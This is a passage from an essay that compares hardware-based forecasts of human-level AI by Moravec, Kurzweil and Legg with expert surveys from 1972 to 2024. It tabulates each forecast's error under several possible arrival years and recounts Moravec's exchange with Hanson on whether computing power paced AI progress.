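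The eight-year forecast missed by three to five years, which is not very impressive timing, but its content has held up well. In 2011 few AI researchers were trying to build systems that learned all these abilities with the same methods, which is roughly how the later systems worked. Legg also had unusual influence over the result, since the company he co-founded built both Gato and MuZero.

In the 2011 interview, Legg was also asked which milestone would mean that human-level AI was no more than five years away. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding between games, and said that "we'll be getting close" then. Gato played many games from raw images with one network, but transferred little between them. If Gato still counts as the milestone, the five years end in 2027.

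### Moravec's order of difficulty

Moravec placed chess and theorem proving in the foothills of his flooded landscape, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He was right about hand-eye coordination, which is still the clearest case of something people do easily and machines do badly. The errors of today's models also fit his view that seeing is harder for machines than reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause, and attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to missing something the picture only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning. The tasks tested visual intuition, so few pure reasoning errors were to be expected, but 5% is still very low.

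Theorem proving fits less well, because Moravec's landscape gave it a single height, while its problems range from relatively easy for computers to among the hardest tasks for them. The flood had certainly reached theorem proving by 1998, since a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, two years earlier. But the hardest mathematics remained beyond computers for another 28 years, long after they had beaten the best players at chess and Go. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not come until 2050.

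Social interaction came earlier than he expected, at least in writing. Chatbots could hold fluent conversations on almost any subject by 2023, three years before AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Robots have also partly reached human level in locomotion, as the 100-meter record shows. A robot that can outrun Bolt on a clear track may still struggle in a family home, where toys, pets and furniture keep moving.

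Moravec explained his ordering by evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and people are not very good at it. This explains why robots lag, but not why typed conversation came before advanced mathematics. The supply of training data explains both better. The internet contains an enormous amount of conversation and ordinary prose, much less advanced mathematics, and almost no recordings of what a hand feels when cloth slips through it. Developers could get around the shortage in mathematics because a computer can check a model's proofs and provide feedback, but there is no equally easy way to check how well a robot folds shirts.

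Robotics researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough. Jonathan Hurst, of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told MIT Technology Review that this premise was fundamentally flawed. Another obstacle, which Fung described, is that a skill learned on one robot transfers poorly to another with different joints, hands and sensors. To deal with this, robotics groups are pooling their recordings. One such project, Open X-Embodiment, has collected more than a million from 22 types of robot. Moravec's plan to copy one trained mind into every robot can work for identical machines, but it doesn't give the whole field a common stock of skills the way text does for language models.

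The first generation of robots he forecast is about 15 years late. He expected it around 2010 and thought buyers would be able to program it for almost any simple chore, which is roughly the stage that the humanoid robots on sale in 2026 have reached. A lack of computing power can't explain the delay. Even his mouselike second generation needed only 10^11 ops, and Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a $3,499 robot computer that went on sale in 2025, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second.

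Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots had the power of a whole brain without all of its skills. By the most generous count of operations, some robots now fit that description. He could reply that his timetable allowed about ten years after the hardware arrived, which gives him until the late 2030s. But his forecast has done worst on the robots he cared most about, even though the computing power arrived early.

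### Grading Kurzweil's 1999 book

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for other people to grade his predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the ratings given by nine people who answered his call, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Averaging by person gave nearly the same result. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

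Kurzweil scored himself far higher. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 of them "entirely correct". He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. In a later count he gave himself 127 out of 147.

Part of the gap comes from how each grader divided the text into predictions. If a sentence contains a safe claim and a bold one, a grader who counts them as two predictions will mark one right and one wrong, while a generous grader who counts them as one may mark it right. Most of the gap seems to come from how loosely Kurzweil read his own words. In his IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie gave the example of three-dimensional chips, which Kurzweil had said would be common by 2009. Kurzweil insisted that many or most chips were already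 built this way. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

Rennie's other complaint was that some of the correct predictions were not very original. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that people would use computers to reach libraries and information services over a network. By then French households had been booking train tickets and sending messages on the state's Minitel terminals for years. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's reputation for foresight, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

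Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. Of their 3,078 judgments, more than half were "false", the lowest rating, and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Only five statements received the same rating from every volunteer who rated them, and all five were rated "false". These were mainly about virtual reality, such as the prediction that a fully convincing artificial environment of touch would be widely available. The best-rated statement was that a human underclass would still exist.

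Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true a few months later, in 2020, because of the pandemic, which he had not foreseen. They still counted as failures because the volunteers were supposed to grade the world of 2019.

Nobody gave the same 172 or 105 statements to other people in 1999, so these scores have no baseline. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance, because many of the statements were quite specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems about right for the 2009 predictions and somewhat generous for the 2019 ones.

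These totals mix AI with medicine, education, fashion and the economy. Kurzweil's claims about software matter most for judging him as a forecaster of AI, and they did better than the rest. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020 noted that Kurzweil had generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while many of his software claims had come true, though often only just before the deadline. Examples included speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted these in 1999 by extrapolating from the language software of the time. Kurzweil was also right in 1999 that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, even though many AI researchers had given up on them. He was wrong to expect the same of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. In the 1980s he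 had expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

His claims about computing equipment were less accurate. He was wrong about chip materials and speed per dollar. He was also wrong that people in 2009 would wear a dozen networked computers in their clothes and jewelry, and that hard disks would be gone by 2019, when data centers still used them.

This pattern is awkward for a forecaster who derived his AI dates from hardware. Translation and speech recognition came roughly on time, using much less computing power than the amount on his curve. If they had needed that much, they should have been late as well.

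### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil also has a bet on his date of 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by then. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The terms are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview four candidates, three humans and one computer, by text for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

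Models have already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was which. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

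Passing a five-minute test does not win the bet, because a judge has two hours to set puzzles, return to earlier answers, and look for knowledge that no single person would have. A current model would have to hide most of its abilities to pass, and companies usually train their chatbots to admit that they are machines, so someone would have to prepare a contestant specially. The remaining obstacles seem to have more to do with this preparation than with intelligence. Kurzweil can win before the end of 2029, but Kapor cannot.

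Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for human-level AI, which he repeated in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Legg's forecast has also changed little. In December 2025 he wrote that he had publicly held the same prediction since 2009, a 50% chance by 2028.

Legg's target became better defined in 2023, when he and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*. On its scale, "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to measuring this for one kind of work. If two equally good freelancers did the same project, each would presumably match or beat the other at least half the time, so a score of 41.3% is not far below a typical professional's level. A competent AGI would also have to reach that level across the many kinds of work that the index leaves out, and the mistakes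 with coffee mugs suggest that some of these will take longer.

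## Comparison with forecasts based on expert judgment

To show that estimating computing power helped, hardware-based forecasts have to be more accurate than the dates informed people gave at about the same time without such a calculation. An exactly right date from Kurzweil or Legg would not be enough on its own. Researchers have collected judgment-based dates since 1972, mostly by asking people who work on AI.

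### Fifty years of surveys

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI, who had estimated how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50 years. The median answer is therefore between 1992 and 2022, or about 2014 if the answers were spread evenly over that period.

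Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil made their best-known forecasts in the three decades before that, when apparently nobody polled experts.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. (Bostrom also wrote the 1998 forecast.) The organizers asked the audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

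Two small polls at meetings of enthusiasts gave earlier dates. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The participants' median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040, and their median for Nobel-quality research was 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011 and got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

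Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and wrote to four groups: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living AI authors. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 among the most cited authors, 29 of whom replied.

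Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the largest surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much harder standard than matching a typical person in most jobs. To get the 2023 survey's date, they fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

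| Survey | People | What they dated | Date for 50% | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Adult human-level intelligence | About 2014 | 42 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2040 | 27 |
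| Grace, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 | 24 |

The Michie and AI@50 rows show the median answer because respondents were not asked for probabilities. In the Grace surveys, only a random subset of the sample answered this question (1,714 people in 2023).

The dates moved back and forth between 2009 and 2022, with no clear direction after allowing for differences in the questions. The Grace date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between her second and third surveys, during which ChatGPT was released. The median date that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave for the first general AI system moved even more, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Both groups moved toward the dates that Kurzweil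 and Legg had been giving for more than a decade.

Survey dates also depend heavily on wording. Grace and her colleagues asked some people about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 this question gave a date more than 69 years later than the question about tasks, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, although anyone who thinks machines can do every task should presumably think they can do every occupation. By comparison, a millionfold error in an estimate of the brain's computing power moves a hardware-based forecast by 40 years, even if price-performance takes two years to double.

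The statistical analysis adds some uncertainty, because the 2047 estimate depends partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves both require judgment calls.

### Forecasts made at about the same time

In the 1970s, the computer scientists Michie polled made better forecasts than Moravec. Moravec thought machines might match people in the 1980s, while nearly three-quarters of those polled expected it to take more than 20 years, including the 42% who correctly said more than 50.

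By the mid-1970s, experts' judgment had only recently improved. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would exist by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser concluded that the failure of such forecasts had made experts much more cautious by the mid-1970s.

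Experts became so cautious that they made almost no judgment-based forecasts to compare with Moravec's from 1988. The collection of predictions Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power to the level of the brain. McCarthy's estimate of "five to 500 years", from the same period, was based on judgment, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

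Kurzweil had predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test and researchers would have reverse-engineered the brain. When 110 people at AI@50 voted on a similar question about the brain, 27 of them, or about a quarter, thought researchers would understand its architecture well enough to simulate human thought by 2031. But only 9 of 123 thought machines would simulate every aspect of intelligence by then. Many of the experts therefore seem to have disagreed with Kurzweil less about progress in neuroscience than about what it would lead to in AI.

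The AGI-09 poll allows a closer comparison, because it also asked about the Turing test. Its median answer of 2040 is 11 years later than Kurzweil's date, even though the participants were enthusiasts and answered a decade after he first published that date.

In a 2011 interview, Legg answered almost the same question as the respondents to the Winter Intelligence poll. All of them gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. The poll's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, and Legg's answer was 2028. But Legg's date was also mostly a judgment, so this compares one person's view with those of 35 others.

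Hardware-based dates were not always earlier. Moravec's 2040, from the late 1990s, is identical to the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### Errors for three possible arrival years

Human-level AI has not arrived, so the table shows how many years too early or too late each forecast date would be if it arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050. For Moravec's 1978 forecast, the table uses 1989, the last year of the decade he named, and for Legg's, it uses the mean of his 2009 distribution.

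| Forecast | Date | If 2028 | If 2035 | If 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 1989 | 39 early | 46 early | 61 early |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | Exact | 7 early | 22 early |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 2040 | 12 late | 5 late | 10 early |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 1 late | 6 early | 21 early |
| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | Exact | 7 early | 22 early |
| Michie poll, 1972 | 2014 | 14 early | 21 early | 36 early |
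| AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | At least 29 late | At least 22 late | At least 7 late |
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2040 | 12 late | 5 late | 10 early |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 2050 | 22 late | 15 late | Exact |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 2040 | 12 late | 5 late | 10 early |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited | 2050 | 22 late | 15 late | Exact |
| Grace, 2016 | 2061 | 33 late | 26 late | 11 late |
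| Grace, 2022 | 2060 | 32 late | 25 late | 10 late |
| Grace, 2023 | 2047 | 19 late | 12 late | 3 early |

The four hardware-based forecasts made from 1988 onward have a median date between 2028 and 2029. The median for the five surveys from 2006 to 2016, counting Müller and Bostrom's once, is 2050. The midpoint between these medians is about 2039, so the survey median will be closer if human-level AI arrives after that, and the hardware-based median if it arrives sooner.

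The result differs somewhat between individual pairs of forecasts. Kurzweil's forecast will be more accurate than the AGI-09 poll if a machine passes the Turing test by 2034, and Legg's will be more accurate than the Winter Intelligence poll if human-level AI arrives before 2039. Moravec's forecast of 2028 will be more accurate than the 2016 Grace survey if human-level AI arrives before about 2044.

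The first column is a serious possibility. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Such a system might not be able to do every other intellectual job. The later columns are more realistic if human-level AI must also be able to do physical work, as it did for Moravec.

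The table overstates the error in the Grace surveys, because their milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would probably come some time after machines that merely match people at intellectual work. If the surveys' milestone came in 2038, ten years after machines matched people at intellectual work, the date from the 2016 survey would be 23 years too late instead of 33, which is still a large error.

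Comparing single dates also hides how unsure the respondents were. Legg's 2011 answers were 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, while the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 2022, 2040 and 2075. If one spreads the probability evenly between these points, the two forecasts look much more alike:

| Arrival year | Legg, chance per year | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, chance per year |
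|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2028 | 4% | 2.2% |
| 2029 to 2040 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

A forecast deserves more credit the more probability it gave to the year human-level AI arrives. Legg would do better than the survey respondents if that year were 2028, but by less than a factor of two, and slightly worse for most of the 2030s. The respondents would do clearly better only after 2050, because they gave those years almost 40% and Legg gave them 10%.

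Bostrom is not in the first table because he never gave a most likely year. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. This doesn't conflict with the survey he later ran, in which the answers imply a chance of roughly a third for high-level machine intelligence by that year.

### Collections of past predictions

Few surveys predate 2006, so one could try to fill the gap with individuals' published predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) analyzes 257 AI predictions made from 1950 onward, which were gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range, and sorted the forecasters into 62 experts and 33 non-experts.

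The experts' predicted dates commonly differed from one another by 50 years. About a third of the experts (34%) predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that expertise improved the predictions.

Most of the forecast dates were still in the future, so their accuracy could not be tested directly. Experts and non-experts can both favor a date about 20 years away and still differ in how often they are right. The statistics also combined hardware-based and judgment-based forecasts, so they don't show which method worked better.

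Armstrong and Sotala discussed the hardware argument separately. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", unexpected new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Moore's law is an extreme example, and they argued that it would have survived most changes to history short of a major catastrophe or the end of the market economy. But a forecaster who dates AI by computing power has to show that AI needs no new insights, and they found that forecasters often skipped this step. They cited Bostrom's 1998 article as an example of this type of forecast.

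They chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge announced in November 2026 supports their point, since Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

Muehlhauser looked at who had made 65 individual forecasts in a version of the same collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three sources account for about 70% of the forecasts.

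The collection is a poor control group. Legg's 2011 forecast comes from one of Kruel's interviews, so comparing Legg with "past predictions" would partly compare him with himself. The futurists of the 1990s read and argued with one another, so 18 similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones. Muehlhauser also suspected that contractors working with the institute had found the forecasts most accessible to people in its circle. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

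Skeptics are probably underrepresented too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that researchers wouldn't know how to connect ten billion artificial neurons even if they had them. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off but gave no year, so his view can't be included in a collection of dates. Most early publications on AI did not mention timing.

### Trend lines and experts in other fields

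Few AI forecasts can be scored, so evidence from other technologies is useful. Armstrong and Sotala cited research showing that simple formulas often outperform experts on tasks that experts do badly, even when the formulas only apply the experts' own criteria. Forecasting AI shares most features of these tasks, since the event is unique and forecasters get almost no feedback.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, compared past forecasts of many technologies with what happened. Quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, gave more accurate dates than qualitative ones. However, forecasts that relied on experts had the highest share of predicted events that took place at all.

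Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for energy costs in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They took experts' past estimates of the 2019 costs of six technologies and calculated what simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time. One kind of model assumed that costs fall steadily over time, as in Moore's law, and another that they fall as production grows. The models' central estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts', and their ranges included the real cost much more often. Both the models and the experts usually underestimated progress.

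These studies support the hardware projection more than the AI date. Meng and colleagues predicted future costs from past costs, which is like predicting the future price of computing from its past price. Predicting human-level AI from the price of computing also requires knowing how the two are related, and neither study tested a step like that. The finding by Fye and colleagues is somewhat closer to predicting an AI date, because it concerns the timing of events.

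### Who underestimated recent progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of recent short-range forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

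The biggest misses were in mathematics. In the Grace survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved two of these about 28 years earlier, Navier-Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveyed 339 experts, was closer. Its median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

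Todd explains that in early 2025 he could see AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he did not know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. These forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than relying on his judgment about whether it would last.

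That supports extrapolation, but not extrapolation from hardware trends. Todd should have followed the trend in AI performance, whereas the price-performance of chips did not suddenly improve in 2024. He also scored only a few questions, over a period when progress happened to speed up. A similar review of a period when progress slowed would have favored the skeptics.

Other reviews are more favorable to the experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a year-end score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 Grace survey and judged the experts' view of overall progress about right. By contrast, Planned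 Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

The 2016 survey respondents had a reasonable sense of when AI would manage particular tasks, but this did not give them a stable date for human-level AI, because they had to guess how many tasks would remain after that. Forecasters who extrapolate hardware have the same problem. They try to solve it by using the brain estimate as a fixed point at which AI should be good enough, which an ordinary survey answer doesn't include.

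### Is the comparison fair?

These comparisons may not show much about the methods, because many of the surveyed experts had little basis for their dates. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That question was about impacts rather than dates, but the result suggests that few had studied the subject closely. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends her methods against several criticisms, including a 15% response rate that she considers normal for a survey of this size. But she also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. Forecasts from people who had spent weeks on the question might have been better, and would have been a fairer test for Moravec, who worked on it for decades.

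The hardware-based forecasts also depended on judgment, because the formula alone gives a date for the computer but not for AI. Armstrong and Sotala observed that even a forecaster who uses computer speed needs to judge why it matters more than other factors. Moravec's largest revision came from his view of funding, Bostrom guessed at the software, Kurzweil kept his 2029 date for AI when his hardware date moved, and Legg had no hardware date.

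Müller and Bostrom also asked their survey respondents which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Faster hardware came fifth, chosen by 37.3%, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures, computational neuroscience and neural networks. The respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with their dates, so those who chose faster hardware did not, as a group, expect AI noticeably sooner. Kurzweil and Legg's early dates may therefore reflect their general optimism about AI as much as their belief in faster computers.

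## Whether computing power drove progress as the forecasters said

A hardware-based forecast assumes that faster computers cause better AI. Of the four forecasters, Moravec argued for this assumption in the most detail, mainly from the history of AI. He argued that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because AI researchers' computers hardly got faster, and that the field revived once they did.

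### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By Moravec's estimate, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful over those thirty years. AI researchers missed out because they kept moving to cheaper machines:

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
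| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1998 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 500 |

Budgets shrank because the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their funders and military research money declined sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. When funding improved in the 1980s, more groups had to share it. Moravec also blamed a lingering belief that the early machines should have been fast enough, which he thought McCarthy and others had passed on to generations of students.

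Moravec's chart puts the AI computers of 1960 between 0.1 and 1 MIPS, so the speed available to a typical program may have grown by up to a factor of ten by 1990, which is still very little compared with a factor of a hundred thousand. A more serious complication is that the number of machines grew, so AI researchers as a whole had much more computing power in 1990 than in 1960. Moravec's argument therefore works only if progress depends on how much speed a single program can use. This is a reasonable assumption for the period, since a vision program that needed 100 MIPS could not easily run on a hundred separate workstations.

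Researchers did have important ideas in those decades, though many proved useful only later. The paper that made backpropagation popular, the first convolutional networks (which look for the same small patterns all over an image) and some basic methods of reinforcement learning all date from the 1980s. McCarthy could cite this as evidence that people can find good ideas on slow machines. Moravec could answer that nobody knew how good these ideas were until computers were fast enough to try them at full size. Both points seem partly right, and together they suggest that slow computers held back the testing of ideas more than their discovery.

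### The revival of the 1990s

From 1990, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, and Moravec matched new abilities to the speeds at which they appeared.

Programs that could read most printed text arrived at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. Programmers built these programs' detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything that way. However, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec dates the 10-MIPS personal computer to 1993, so by his own figures the first good reading programs came a few years before ordinary personal computers were fast enough.

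Speech recognition developed similarly. In 1992, a Carnegie Mellon program called Sphinx II could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Without those recordings, faster hardware would have been much less useful.

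Moravec estimated that a computer driving a vehicle needs 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex patches of gray, as early self-driving vans did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles had about 100 MIPS. In 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, while a person worked the pedals.

These examples fit Moravec's account, but they can't show that speed caused the progress, because methods and data improved during the same years. Chess is a better comparison because, unlike most other AI researchers, chess programmers kept getting faster computers throughout the slow decades. Chess programs played very badly in the late 1950s, and one beat Kasparov in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine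 could explore.

Computing time also mattered for the proof of the Robbins conjecture. According to Moravec, the program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The same run would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS, and few researchers would have waited that long to find out whether it worked.

### Hanson's question

In the published exchange about Moravec's article, Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided Moravec's example fields of chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought processor speed was the main limit there. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec had therefore found that progress tracked speed in the fields where everyone expected it to.

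Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether researchers would gather those terabytes as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that larger systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

Hanson also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse this. The speed of an ordinary workstation was the wrong thing to plot if progress depended instead on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

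Moravec had tried one of these in 1992. Its 4,096 processors spent so much time passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of them, which two workstations like the one on his desk could have matched. He also calculated that pooling equipment, by moving it from 99% of AI sites to the other 1%, would have given each of the remaining sites a hundred times as much power, a lead of about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's own logic the plan would still speed up progress. Hanson was right, since a 90% cut would still leave a tenfold gain, equal to more than three years of yearly doublings.

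Moravec then made a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. A workstation would start at 100 MIPS, the price of computing would halve every year, and AI would require 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, in workstations | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
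| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

He redistributed only the money for computers. If the last ten researchers also got the salaries of the 990 people fired, their computers would be almost twice as powerful, and the date would be about another year earlier.

Even so, Moravec did not believe the last row. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers and machines would produce. He noted that if adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of researchers.

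Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, reminded Moravec of the Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines that could perform many logical inferences per second but achieved little. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most AI researchers thought, since a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to become as intelligent as a human. This is a good reason to think a great deal of computing power is necessary, but it doesn't answer Duch's point that a fast machine is of little use with the wrong method.

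By the end of the exchange, Moravec had made his claim more modest. He agreed that if someone gave a few researchers 10^14 ops overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. He now called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time. This weaker claim is more plausible but less useful for a thirty-year forecast, because conditions can change over that time.

### When a few laboratories got the computers

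The AI industry has since tried something close to the plan Hanson described. A few companies now train their models on computers that no university could afford. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

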